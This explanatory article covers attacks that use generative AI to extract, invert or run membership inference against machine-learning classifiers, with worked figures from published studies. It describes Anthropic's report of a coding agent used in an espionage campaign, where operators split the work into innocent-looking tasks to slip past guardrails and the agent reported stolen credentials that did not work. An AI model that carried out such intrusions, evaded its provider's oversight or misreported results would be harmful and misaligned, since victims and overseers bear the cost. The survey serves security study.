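# Using generative AI to attack machine-learning models

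## What it means to attack a model rather than a computer

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The examples may be private and the model may have cost a great deal to build, so both are worth stealing. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have shown that an outsider can extract information about both without breaking into the server. The outsider sends inputs, as any customer would, and works out from the replies how the model behaves, whose records it was trained on, or roughly what those records looked like.

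Generative AI, meaning models that produce images and text on request, has become a tool for attacking machine-learning models, mainly because it can supply inputs that attackers once had to collect. Researchers disagree about how much that changes. Some expect outsiders with no data, or amateurs who leave the engineering to an AI agent, to carry out attacks that only specialists used to attempt. Others think the threat that matters is the copying of leading language models, and still others think the danger as a whole is overstated.

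### A classifier and its answers

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier for skin lesions. Its staff gathered several thousand photographs, and dermatologists labelled each one, for example as "melanoma" or "harmless mole". These labelled photographs are the training data. An algorithm then adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the model's answers fitted the labels. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked a similar model in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, a two-class melanoma classifier trained on 9,000 images. For a new photograph, the hospital's model returns a confidence vector, a list of scores, one for each possible class, that add up to 1. With seven classes, it might give 0.81 to melanoma, 0.12 to harmless mole and 0.07 in total to the other five. The class with the highest score is the predicted label.

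What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied commercial services that train models for customers, and called a model white-box if users could download a working version, including its parameters. With a black-box model, users can only send queries and see the answers. Some black-box services return the whole confidence vector and others return only the label, which makes a large difference to an attacker.

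An attacker can copy a logistic regression model, a simple two-class model, by querying it. The model computes its confidence as p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is the input and the weights w and the constant β are the secret parameters. This rearranges to log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. The attacker knows x and p, so each query yields one linear equation in the unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough to recover the parameters of a model with d input features. On Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues made an exact copy of their own digit-recognition model with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Their attacks still worked against services that withheld the confidence values, but needed up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model.

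### Three attacks

Algebra like this seldom works on deep neural networks, so the attacker usually trains a copy, which is called model extraction. If T is the target model, the goal is a surrogate model S such that S(x) = T(x) for the inputs that matter. A rival company could pay for a few thousand queries to the hospital's classifier, record the answers, train its own network on the pairs and sell the result without hiring a dermatologist. It would not have the hospital's actual parameters. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that one can multiply everything entering a neuron of a common type by some positive number, divide everything leaving it by the same number, and get a network with different parameters but identical behaviour, so no number of queries can tell the two apart. The paper also separates two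 motives. A thief wants a copy that does the job well, while someone on reconnaissance wants one that repeats the target's mistakes too, in order to rehearse further attacks on it.

In membership inference, an attacker with access to T tries to determine whether a given record x was in T's training data. Suppose a hospital trained its classifier only on people it had treated for skin cancer, and an insurer has a photograph of a customer's mole. Learning that the photograph was in the training data would reveal the customer's diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example, with a patient's clinical record and a model for drug dosage. The attack is possible because models often behave differently on examples from their training data, typically with more confidence. This is especially true if they have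 overfitted, meaning they have learned the quirks of those examples along with the general pattern.

The attacker still has to learn what that difference looks like, and he cannot check his guesses against the target. Shokri and colleagues solved this with shadow models, which the attacker trains to resemble the target. He knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so he queries it with those records and with others, labels the outputs "in" or "out", and trains a second classifier to tell them apart. He then gives that classifier the target's output for the insurer's photograph. Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models per dataset; *ML-Leaks* (2018) needed only one.

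*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stronger version, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which requires much more computation. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the photograph and some without it, and fits a bell curve to the scores from each group. He then computes how likely the target's score is under each curve and uses the ratio of the two likelihoods as evidence for membership. This accounts for some photographs being easier to classify than others. A textbook melanoma, for example, gets a high score from any decent model, whether or not it was in the training data.

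Model inversion works backwards from a classifier's outputs to its inputs. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) describes two versions. In data reconstruction, the attacker has the output T(x) for some hidden input and tries to recover x, as when a patient posts her seven scores on a forum but not the photograph. In training class inference, the attacker has only the name of a class and tries to produce a typical member of it, such as the sort of lesion the hospital labels melanoma. How intrusive that is depends on the class. In a face-recognition system each class is one person, so a typical member looks like that person, but "melanoma" covers many patients, and a typical melanoma may belong to none of them. Shokri and colleagues stressed that inversion does not produce an actual record from the training data. Recovering actual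 records word for word or pixel for pixel is a separate attack called training data extraction.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies membership inference and inversion as attacks from a model to its data, and extraction as an attack from one model to another. It also notes that one kind of attack often prepares for the other. An attacker who has extracted a good surrogate has white-box access to it, and can use it to try attacks that the black-box target did not allow.

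### Why attackers have needed data of their own

Nearly all of these attacks start from auxiliary data, meaning data similar to the target model's training set. Each attack needs these data for a different reason.

An extraction attack needs inputs to send as queries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like static. The hospital's classifier will label static, but those labels reveal little about how it classifies skin. Jagielski and colleagues warned that this kind of extraction is hard without natural data. When they attacked a model trained on 1 billion proprietary images, they drew their queries from a public set of 1.3 million.

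Membership inference needs data to train the shadow models on, and a shadow model is only informative if it resembles the target. *ML-Leaks* assumes the attacker has a dataset from the same distribution as the target's training data. Carlini and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of the attack, a game in which the attacker may draw any number of samples from that distribution.

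Inversion is difficult because the seven scores, which must add up to 1, contain only six free numbers, while the photograph contains 3,072, so a vast number of images would produce the same scores. Picking a plausible one takes knowledge of what skin looks like in general. Yang and colleagues suggested that someone inverting a face recogniser could collect faces of other people from the internet as auxiliary data. Much of the detail in any reconstruction, even a convincing one, therefore comes from such data and not from the target.

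Faces are easy to collect, but clinical photographs are mostly held by hospitals, and the lack of auxiliary data has accidentally given models trained on them real but incomplete protection. Shokri and colleagues had already described how an attacker could instead use a noisy version of the real data, published statistics about the population, or records generated by querying the target itself. To generate a record, the attacker starts with random entries, changes a few at a time, and keeps each change that does not lower the target's confidence in the chosen class. The attacker saves the record once that confidence is high enough. They tried this on shopping records made of 600 yes-or-no entries. With entirely synthetic records for the shadow models, membership inference was right 90% of the time against models trained by Google's service, compared with 94% with real records and 50% for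 guessing.

Data-free attacks, in which the attacker makes the inputs instead of collecting real data, are about as old as the field. But Shokri and colleagues expected their search for inputs to fail on high-resolution images, where blindly changing a few pixels doesn't bring the search closer to a useful input. An attacker can make these images with a generator, the generative model used as a tool in the attack.

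### How generators produce data

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. Training gradually adds noise to real pictures. Each step t computes xₜ = √αₜ · xₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε, where ε is random noise and αₜ is a number slightly below 1. At α = 0.99, each pixel keeps 99.5% of its value and picks up noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 1,000 such steps, less than 1% of the original is left. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in these pictures, and therefore how to undo a step. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and undoes the steps one at a time, with an encoded text prompt steering each of them. It also adds a little fresh noise along the way, so someone who wants 1,000 different photographs of moles can run the same prompt 1,000 times.

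A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: p(x₁, …, xₘ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁). Models that generate output this way are called autoregressive (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021, *Generative Models for Security*). After "the patient has an itchy" the model might give "mole" 0.3 and "rash" 0.4. The program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. A prompt is the text it starts from. To attack a classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and hostile, an attacker would ask the language model for a few hundred reviews of each kind.

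Attacks *with* generative models are easy to confuse with attacks *on* them, and Bauer and Bindschaedler cover the two in separate chapters. Someone who gets a chatbot to reproduce its training text is attacking a generative model, while someone who generates images of moles and sends them to the hospital's classifier is using a generative model to attack an ordinary one. Copying a chatbot can be both, because the target is a generative model and the attacker may use a second language model to write the questions whose answers train the copy. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, or adversarial distillation when the owner has not agreed to it, as in the campaigns that leading developers complain of. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) classify such copying as a form of extraction in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*.

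### Measuring success

A surrogate can be judged by its accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it labels correctly, and by its agreement with the target, which is the share on which the two give the same answer. Some papers call agreement fidelity. Suppose the hospital's classifier labels 920 of 1,000 test photographs correctly (92% accuracy) and a surrogate labels 900 correctly (90%). Their agreement could be anywhere from 82% to 98%. It is 98% if the surrogate repeats all 80 of the target's mistakes and adds 20 of its own, and 82% if the two never mislabel the same photograph. A thief might not care which surrogate they have, but the one with 82% agreement is a poor guide to the target for reconnaissance.

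Accuracy is a poor measure for membership inference, because half the test records are usually members of the training set and random guessing scores 50%. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. They found the same problem in a real attack, which labels the records that the target model fits best as members. Its overall accuracy was 60%, but its most confident 1% of predictions were right 48% of the time.

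Many papers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. If two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, it includes some so lax that no attacker would use them.

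Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR). To measure TPR at 1% FPR, an evaluator could test the attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flags 10 non-members. If the attack also flags 50 members, its TPR is 5%, compared with 1% for random guessing. Of the 60 people flagged, 50 are members, so a flag is right 83% of the time. However, real populations are rarely half members. With 9,000 non-members instead of 1,000, the same attack wrongly flags 90 of them, and a flag is right only 36% of the time. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) argue on similar grounds that earlier evaluations made membership inference look more reliable than it is.

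The usual measure for inversion is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between original and reconstructed pixels. For example, if four pixels have values 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 and the reconstruction has 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0 and 0, and the error is 0.0125. This number means little without a comparison, since a plain grey square of 0.5 would score 0.045, which also sounds small. Ye and colleagues also report how many reconstructions the target model assigns to the right class. That helps, but the model can classify an image correctly even when it doesn't look like the person it is supposed to show.

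### From purpose-built networks to general ones

The first inversion attack recovered patients' genetic markers from a simple linear model in personalised medicine. Later attempts on face recognisers produced blurred images, and the blur was worse for more complex networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, got much better results with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other. One generates images from random numbers, the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve.

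They trained their generative model on public photographs of people who did not appear in the target's training data, so that it learned faces in general. Then they searched its random inputs z for the one that minimised L_prior(z) + λ · L_id(z). The first term penalises pictures that look unreal, and the second, weighted 100 times as heavily, penalises pictures that the target does not recognise as the chosen person. The search needed white-box access to the target. By their account, it improved the rate of correct identification by about 75% over the earlier method. The approach caught on, and *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey, describes a generative model as part of the basic set-up for inverting deep networks.

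Extraction attacks changed in the same way a little later. Jagielski and colleagues had remarked in 2019 that progress in generative modelling would probably remove the need for natural data. From about 2020, attackers trained small generative networks against a single target, producing images that did not have to resemble anything recognisable. They typically rewarded the network for inputs on which the surrogate and target disagreed, because the surrogate could learn the most from those.

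All of this took skill and had to start afresh for every new target. General-purpose generators have changed that, because they are powerful, already trained and open to anyone who can write a prompt. Ye and colleagues used such generators for all three attacks in 2025. The attacks still depend on real data, which the generator's developer collected on a scale no attacker could match (Ye and colleagues cite 400 million captioned images for OpenAI's DALL-E). What the attacker can get out depends on what the developer put in, which is plenty for cats and lorries but may be very little for rarer skin diseases.

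## How this differs from using generative AI in cyberattacks

Most literature on malicious uses of generative AI is about cyberattacks, which target computer systems and their users. In those attacks, the generator writes phishing emails or malicious code, or helps find a way into a network. An attacker who generates pictures of moles to copy the hospital's classifier requests none of these things, so the generator's provider is unlikely to recognise the attack.

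### Cyberattacks at five levels

*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks that use language models into five levels, by the part of a computer system they affect. Ye and colleagues use the same levels.

- Hardware: a chip's timing or power use can reveal the secret keys it is processing, and a language model can help to analyse the measurements.
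- Operating system: researchers connected a language model to a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine, where it looked for weaknesses and proposed attacks that a program then carried out.
- Software: this is mostly malware. In one experiment a language model produced several versions of the same malicious code, and the detection rates of antivirus scanners ranged from 4% to 55%.
- Network: this is mostly phishing. One researcher generated personalised messages for more than 600 British members of parliament.
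- User: this covers misinformation, fraud, faked research and other ways of deceiving people.

The levels overlap, since a phishing email also deceives a person. Yao and colleagues found 54 papers on such attacks, of which more than 30 covered user-level attacks. They attributed this to the models' human-like reasoning and conversation, and noted that the models of 2023 had no direct access to operating systems or hardware. They warned that the threat could grow if the models gained that access.

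Agents now have much of that access. An agent is a language model that plans, runs code and acts on the results over many steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected login details and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Some of the login details the agent reported obtaining did not work, so the operators had to check its results. These are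 Anthropic's own findings, and the company could see only what happened on its own model.

The five levels do not include trained models. Yao and colleagues discuss extraction and inference attacks in a separate chapter on the weaknesses of language models themselves. Using one model as a tool to attack another, as Ye and colleagues did, doesn't quite fit either chapter.

### Comparing the two

A cyberattack usually starts from a fault or a mistake. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) gives an example of each. In the first, the login page of a service-desk program did not properly check what visitors typed, so an attacker could enter commands for the database behind it. In the second, an employee of a multinational company transferred 25.6 million US dollars after a video conference in which all the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes.

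An attacker can copy the hospital's classifier without exploiting a software bug or deceiving an employee. The classifier is designed to return scores, such as 0.81 for melanoma, and the attacker can use the same scores that inform a diagnosis to train a surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the field as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine-learning systems. Membership inference is somewhat more like exploiting a bug, because overfitting makes it easier and better training can reduce overfitting.

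Attackers also use the generator's output differently. In a cyberattack, the output is the means of attack or helps carry it out, so an email has to convince somebody and malicious code has to run. In an attack on a model, the output is only data. A generated picture of a mole harms nobody, and it becomes useful to the attacker when the target model labels it. The picture doesn't have to be very good, because the attacker can discard a bad one and generate another.

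The two kinds of attack differ in what the victim loses. Al-Azzawi, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks*, reviewed 11 studies from 2015 to 2023 and found five kinds of target: general data (personal, medical, financial or governmental), web addresses, social media profiles, passwords and the details of computer systems. None of the targets was a machine-learning model. An intruder on the hospital's server could take the patients' actual photographs, and could also delete them or hold them to ransom. An attacker who only queries the classifier gets a copy of its behaviour, a probability that some patient's photograph was in the training data, or an approximate picture, and the hospital still has everything it had before. The hospital may lose customers to a cheaper rival if somebody copies the classifier, but inferring who was in the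 training data harms the patients, who probably never knew that the classifier existed.

Intruders tend to leave evidence because they have to change things. In one operation that Anthropic describes, the agent created a new user account as a way back in. It also tested stolen credentials on one system after another, activity that server logs typically record. Queries to a classifier leave records too, but each one looks like ordinary customer use. An unusual number or pattern of queries may still expose the attacker. Once he has a surrogate, he can study it on his own computer, where the hospital has no logs.

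The last difference is how the attack can be stopped. The developer of the service-desk program can correct the login page, and the attack then fails against every copy that has the update. According to the public record of the flaw, the developer never replied to the person who reported it. No update can stop employees from being deceived, but a company can require a second signature for large transfers. A classifier's owner can likewise make the attack harder but not end it. The hospital could return only the label, add noise to the scores or limit the number of queries, but each of these makes the service a little worse for honest users. Ye and colleagues point out that noisy scores are a particular problem in medicine, where doctors may rely on the exact values.

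### Requests that look harmless

The purpose of a request for phishing text or malware is usually clear from the prompt. If someone asks for an email in which a bank tells a customer to confirm her password, the provider can refuse, or at least flag the account. By contrast, Ye and colleagues used the prompt "Generate a single (class name), in a realistic style, with a clear background" to attack a classifier of everyday objects. An illustrator or a schoolteacher might make the same request with "cat" as the class name.

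Better filters would not solve this. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) observe in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that guardrails on a model's output assume that harmful intent shows up in individual prompts or responses. In this attack, it doesn't show up in either. If attackers and illustrators send identical prompts, a filter that blocks 30% of the attackers' requests will also block 30% of the illustrators', and the provider could stop the attack only by refusing everyone's requests for pictures of cats.

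Monitoring whole accounts instead of single prompts may not help much, because the attack needs few images. Ye and colleagues generated between 150 and 300 images per class for the ten-class object classifier, or 3,000 at most, and needed no more than 1,000 for the two-class melanoma classifier. A provider could notice someone ordering equal numbers of pictures in ten fixed categories, which probably means they are building a dataset. But plenty of people build datasets to train their own classifiers, and their orders would look the same. The attacker can also avoid monitoring altogether by running a model on their own machine, where a provider cannot see what they do with it. Ye and colleagues made their images with a version of Stable Diffusion XL, which anyone can download.

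Cyberattackers do not always reveal their intent. The operators in the espionage campaign split their work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and told the agent that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Zhuo and colleagues treat this as a general weakness of guardrails, because a series of harmless-looking actions can produce a harmful result.

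The two kinds of attack differ in how much the AI provider can learn from its own records. Anthropic had all the tasks from the cyberattack on its own systems, and together they amounted to breaking into other people's networks. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and over the following ten days the company banned the accounts as it identified them. In an attack on a classifier, the generator's provider has only a collection of cat pictures. The incriminating part comes afterwards, when the attacker sends the pictures to the target and trains a surrogate on the replies. The target's owner has a record of those queries, but neither the owner nor the provider has any reason to contact the other. The owner is much better placed to notice something, so refusals and monitoring by the provider can contribute less here than they do against cyberattacks.

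This depends on the target, however. To copy a classifier that detects malware or hate speech, an attacker needs examples of malware or hate speech, and a commercial provider may well refuse to write them. If the target is a chatbot, its developer receives the attacker's queries directly and can look for patterns in them. And if the attacker leaves both the queries and the training to an agent, the agent's provider can see both. Even then, the provider would have trouble recognizing an attack, because labelling images with one model in order to train another is routine in machine learning. It is an attack only if the target's owner has not agreed to it, and the provider may have no way of knowing that.

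### One field or two

Some researchers group the two kinds of misuse together. Girhepuje, Verma and Raina (2024), in *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity*, describe a single field of offensive AI with two halves, "offensive against AI" and "offensive using AI". They argue that a company's models are valuable intellectual property that its security team often struggles to protect, and that attackers mostly want money, whatever they attack. The same team probably has to deal with both kinds of misuse, which is a practical reason to study them together. Using an image generator to copy a classifier also belongs to both halves, so a survey of the whole field is less likely to overlook it.

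The term "offensive AI" has no settled meaning. Mehra and colleagues first define it as AI used to attack assets that are not AI. A few pages later, they report a grouping from earlier work with two categories, one of which is attacks on machine-learning models, and then consider only the other.

Their method shows that tools made for cyberattacks fit attacks on models awkwardly. It estimates how much effort an attacker would need to use AI at each of four steps: reconnaissance, weaponisation (hiding malicious code in a file, for example), delivery and exploitation. A step scores 0 if a ready-made AI tool exists, 1 if the attacker would have to train one but has a dataset, 2 if the attacker would first have to generate the data automatically, and 3 if the attacker could not do that. The overall result is the lowest of the four scores. The faulty login page gets 0, meaning that it is very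 easy to exploit with AI. Someone copying the hospital's classifier hides no code and delivers no package, so weaponisation and delivery have no real counterpart. The method's question about data is still the right one, since a generator lets an attacker produce a dataset automatically.

The boundary is clearest when the attacker only sends queries. If he instead breaks into the hospital's server and copies the model's parameters, he has committed an ordinary cyberattack. The break-in leaves the usual traces, and a patch may prevent the next one. He also has the model itself, which is better than any surrogate. An agent like the one in the espionage campaign could in principle steal the parameter file like any other file.

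Hardware attacks are harder to classify. Ye and colleagues mention an experiment that recovered a neural network's parameters with Rowhammer, which disturbs the contents of a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Yao and colleagues list a hardware study that used language models to analyse signals from an accelerator, a chip built for running neural networks. They classify it as a cyberattack, but its target is the equipment on which a model runs. The two kinds of attack can also follow one another. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which people wearing specially designed glasses caused misidentifications in high-security settings. An attacker could practise on a surrogate of the face recogniser before trying to enter a secured building.

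Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but not by the attacker's tools. They list extraction, membership inference and reconstruction (which includes inversion) as "privacy compromises" of predictive systems such as classifiers. They list membership inference again among the attacks on generative systems, but not extraction, so copying a chatbot has no entry of its own. Generative systems also have a class of "misuse violations", but the only technique listed under it is prompt injection, in which the attacker's text gets a model to ignore its instructions or restrictions. The generator's part in the attack by Ye and colleagues would not count as misuse in this sense, because asking for a picture of a cat overrides no restriction. The attack would therefore go under privacy compromises,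 as would one that used real photographs.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, modelled on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattack techniques. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) compared their own list of attacks with ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy. ATLAS classes membership inference, inversion and extraction as "exfiltration" through the interface that answers a model's queries. Exfiltration usually means smuggling data out of a network, so MITRE treats querying a model as a way of stealing from it. Kiribuchi and colleagues found no ATLAS entry that matched Rowhammer, and its counterpart in NIST's taxonomy was model extraction, alongside attacks that use only queries. They gave Rowhammer its own category because they sort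 attacks by technical method.

All of these schemes use the same entry for extraction whether the attacker photographed, downloaded or generated the query images, so counting incidents by category would not show how many involved generative AI.

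## The case that generated data opens model attacks to outsiders

Attackers have mostly needed their own data, and *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), a paper on copying classifiers, assumes that they can rarely find suitable data on the internet. Ye and colleagues argue that this scarcity no longer protects the target, because attackers can get the data from a general-purpose generator. They make this argument for extraction, membership inference and inversion, but it depends mostly on extraction. Their membership inference attack uses the extracted copy as its shadow model, and their inversion attack reuses the generated images.

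### From the internet to one classifier

Ye and colleagues infer that a general-purpose generator's training data very probably cover the target's, as long as the two deal with similar subjects, because developers train such generators on so much of the internet. The attacker then doesn't need to know what is in the target's training data, only the names of its classes, which owners usually publish so that customers can understand the answers. If the owner keeps the names secret, Jagielski and colleagues say an attacker can generally work them out by querying the model, although the exact inputs it expects are harder to discover.

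Attackers without data used to start from random noise. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) estimates the chance of finding a useful image at random at about one in ten million for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The paper cites a figure of 20 million queries for DFME, an earlier data-free method that trains a small generative network against the target. It also estimates that Amazon would charge about $2,400 to label all of CIFAR-10, so DFME saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012. A general-purpose generator can draw a recognisable cat at the first attempt, so an attacker who uses one should need far fewer queries.

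But generated images can cover the same subject as a particular set of photographs without matching them. A generator prompted for a cat tends to produce a very clear image, while the cats in CIFAR-10 are 32 pixels wide and often hard to make out. Most of the method is meant to reduce this difference.

### The method step by step

The attacker first uses the generator to produce samples of each class and sends them to the target model. If the target does not classify an image generated as melanoma as such, the attacker discards the image.

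The next step, augmentation, adds less perfect examples. The attacker picks one of the remaining melanomas at random, makes a batch of copies with a little random noise, and sends them to the target. If the target labels every copy melanoma, the attacker keeps the batch and makes another with more noise. Once any copy gets a different label, the noise has crossed the decision boundary, where the target's output changes from one class to another, so the attacker drops that batch and stops. The kept copies range from nearly clean to very noisy, and give the surrogate examples of roughly how far the class extends. The published procedure starts from a single image per class, though an attacker could repeat it with others.

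In the third step, the attacker removes outliers. They average the target's confidence vectors for all the samples in a class to get the class's centroid. They then measure how far each sample in the other classes lies from this centroid, and drop any sample whose distance is more than three standard deviations from the average for its own class. They repeat this with every class's centroid.

Suppose the hospital's classifier had only two classes, melanoma and harmless mole, and the centroid of the generated harmless moles was (0.1, 0.9). The attacker has 20 generated melanomas. The classifier gives 19 of them the vector (0.9, 0.1) and the last one (0.55, 0.45). The distance from the centroid is √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13 for the 19 and √(0.45² + 0.45²) = 0.64 for the last. The average distance is 1.11 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the filter keeps distances between about 0.78 and 1.43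 and drops the last image.

That image was the closest to the decision boundary, so it may have been the most informative of the 20. The filter dropped it only because such images were rare in this set. If five of the 20 had scored 0.55, the standard deviation would have been about 0.21 and the filter would have kept all five.

Finally, the attacker trains the surrogate on part of the remaining data and compares it with the target on the rest. If the surrogate does worse, the attacker can change its design or generate more samples.

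Ye and colleagues say that extraction works the same way if the target returns only labels. But the filter cannot work the same way with labels alone. By this stage the target has classified every remaining melanoma as melanoma, so they all have the vector (1, 0) and none can be an outlier.

### How good the surrogates were

Ye and colleagues tested the method on five public datasets. The three image sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and the two-class melanoma set. The two text sets are BBC news items in five categories and IMDB film reviews, which are either favourable or hostile. They compared their surrogates with one that had the target's own training data and architecture, and with one trained on random pixels or random words that the target had labelled. The table gives the accuracy of each model. Its last column gives the smallest number of queries consistent with the sample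 counts in the paper's appendix.

| Dataset | Target | Surrogate: real training data | Surrogate: generated data, augmented | Surrogate: generated data only | Surrogate: random noise | Queries, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 95.9% | 60.7% | 51,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 85.3% | 82.6% | 67.2% | 38.3% | 62,500 |
| Melanoma | 92.3% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 81.6% | 82.3% | 11,000 |
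| BBC news | 95.5% | 90.4% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 74.8% | 11,000 |
| IMDB | 86.7% | 85.5% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 62.4% | 2,200 |

With no data, the attacker built a surrogate that came within 3 percentage points of one trained on the real data on CIFAR-10, and the gap was under 5 points on every dataset. The choice of generator made little difference. A different image generator, Openjourney, gave 81.8% on CIFAR-10, and replacing GPT-4 with Google's Gemini gave 80.2% on IMDB. A long, machine-written prompt for the CIFAR-10 images did about as well as the one-line prompt, so the attacker doesn't seem to need much skill at writing prompts.

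Surrogates trained on generated data agreed with the target slightly less often than those trained on real data, at 83.7% compared with 89.4% on CIFAR-10 and 89.2% compared with 92.8% on melanoma. The IMDB figure is doubtful. The main results give 86.7%, which is also the target's accuracy, but agreement never exceeded 81.6% in the tests that varied the number of generated reviews.

Without augmentation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.6% to 67.2%. (The 80.6% figure is lower than the one in the table because results varied by a point or two between experiments.) Increasing the number of generated images from 150 to 300 per class raised accuracy from 71.5% to 82.3%.

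The noisy copies also account for nearly all the queries, so the attack needs few generated images but many queries to the target. For CIFAR-10, the appendix lists 250 generated images and 6,000 noisy copies per class. The attacker has to send each of them to the target at least once, which takes at least 62,500 queries, more than the number of images in CIFAR-10. The melanoma attack takes at least 11,000 queries, compared with a training set of 9,000 images.

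The method is still cheap. Generating the 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 took about 10 hours with a free model, and the subscription for the language model cost $20 a month. By the measure that Shafran and colleagues use, 62,500 queries would cost less than labelling the real photographs as long as each query cost less than about 4 cents, which is some 320 times the break-even price for DFME. But Shafran and colleagues also found that an attacker with 3,000 real photographs of the right kind could extract a CIFAR-10 model and would break even at 80 cents a query. A small set of real photographs may therefore still be better value than generated data, even though generated data are a big improvement on static.

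### The proof behind the filter

Ye and colleagues also offer a proof that the filter brings the generated data closer to the target's training data. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is how often x occurs in the real data and Q(x) how often it occurs in the generated data. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and infinite if some x occurs in the real data but never in the generated data.

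Suppose the filter removes a share r of the generated data. The remaining probabilities add up to 1 − r, so each kept sample's probability rises to Q′(x) = Q(x)/(1 − r), while each removed sample's probability drops to zero. The proof has to show that KL(P‖Q) is larger than KL(P‖Q′). The kept samples contribute a positive amount to the difference, because Q′ is larger than Q for them. The removed samples contribute two terms, one with Q and one with Q′. The published proof includes the Q term but omits the Q′ term, which is the one that can be infinite.

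Dermatologists often lay a ruler next to a lesion before photographing it. Suppose that 5% of the generated melanomas include a ruler, that these images get unusual scores, and that the filter removes them all. If none of the hospital's photographs includes a ruler, the divergence falls by ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, as the proof predicts. If one in a hundred does, the divergence is infinite, because the filtered data contain no such images. The proof therefore holds only if the real data have nothing in the region that the filter removes. Even then, the gain is likely to be small. If the distances follow a bell curve, a three-standard-deviation rule removes about 0.3% of the samples per centroid, which lowers the divergence by about 0.003.

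A surrogate can do well without having seen a ruler, so an infinite divergence doesn't necessarily make it a poor one. Whether the filter improves the surrogate matters more in practice, and the paper doesn't settle that. Ye and colleagues plot the CIFAR-10 data before and after filtering and find that the classes look better separated afterward, but they report no extraction without the filter. The filter also can't detect a mistake that the generator makes consistently. The centroids come from generated images, so if the generator draws every melanoma in the same wrong way, the centroid shifts with them and none of them is an outlier.

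### What the generators may already have seen

A larger doubt concerns the five datasets, which have all been public for years. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the generators may have trained on them. If GPT-4 trained on the IMDB reviews, it could have written close variants of them, and the experiment would be weak evidence about a company whose reviews never left its servers. The argument is that a generator covers the target's *subject*, but a test on public data cannot show whether the attack worked for that reason or because the generator had seen the target's data.

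They therefore built their own dataset, called PET. They filmed four videos of cats, downloaded three videos each of dogs and birds from YouTube, and extracted the frames. The surrogate reached 86.1% accuracy and 88.3% agreement, in line with the results on public data.

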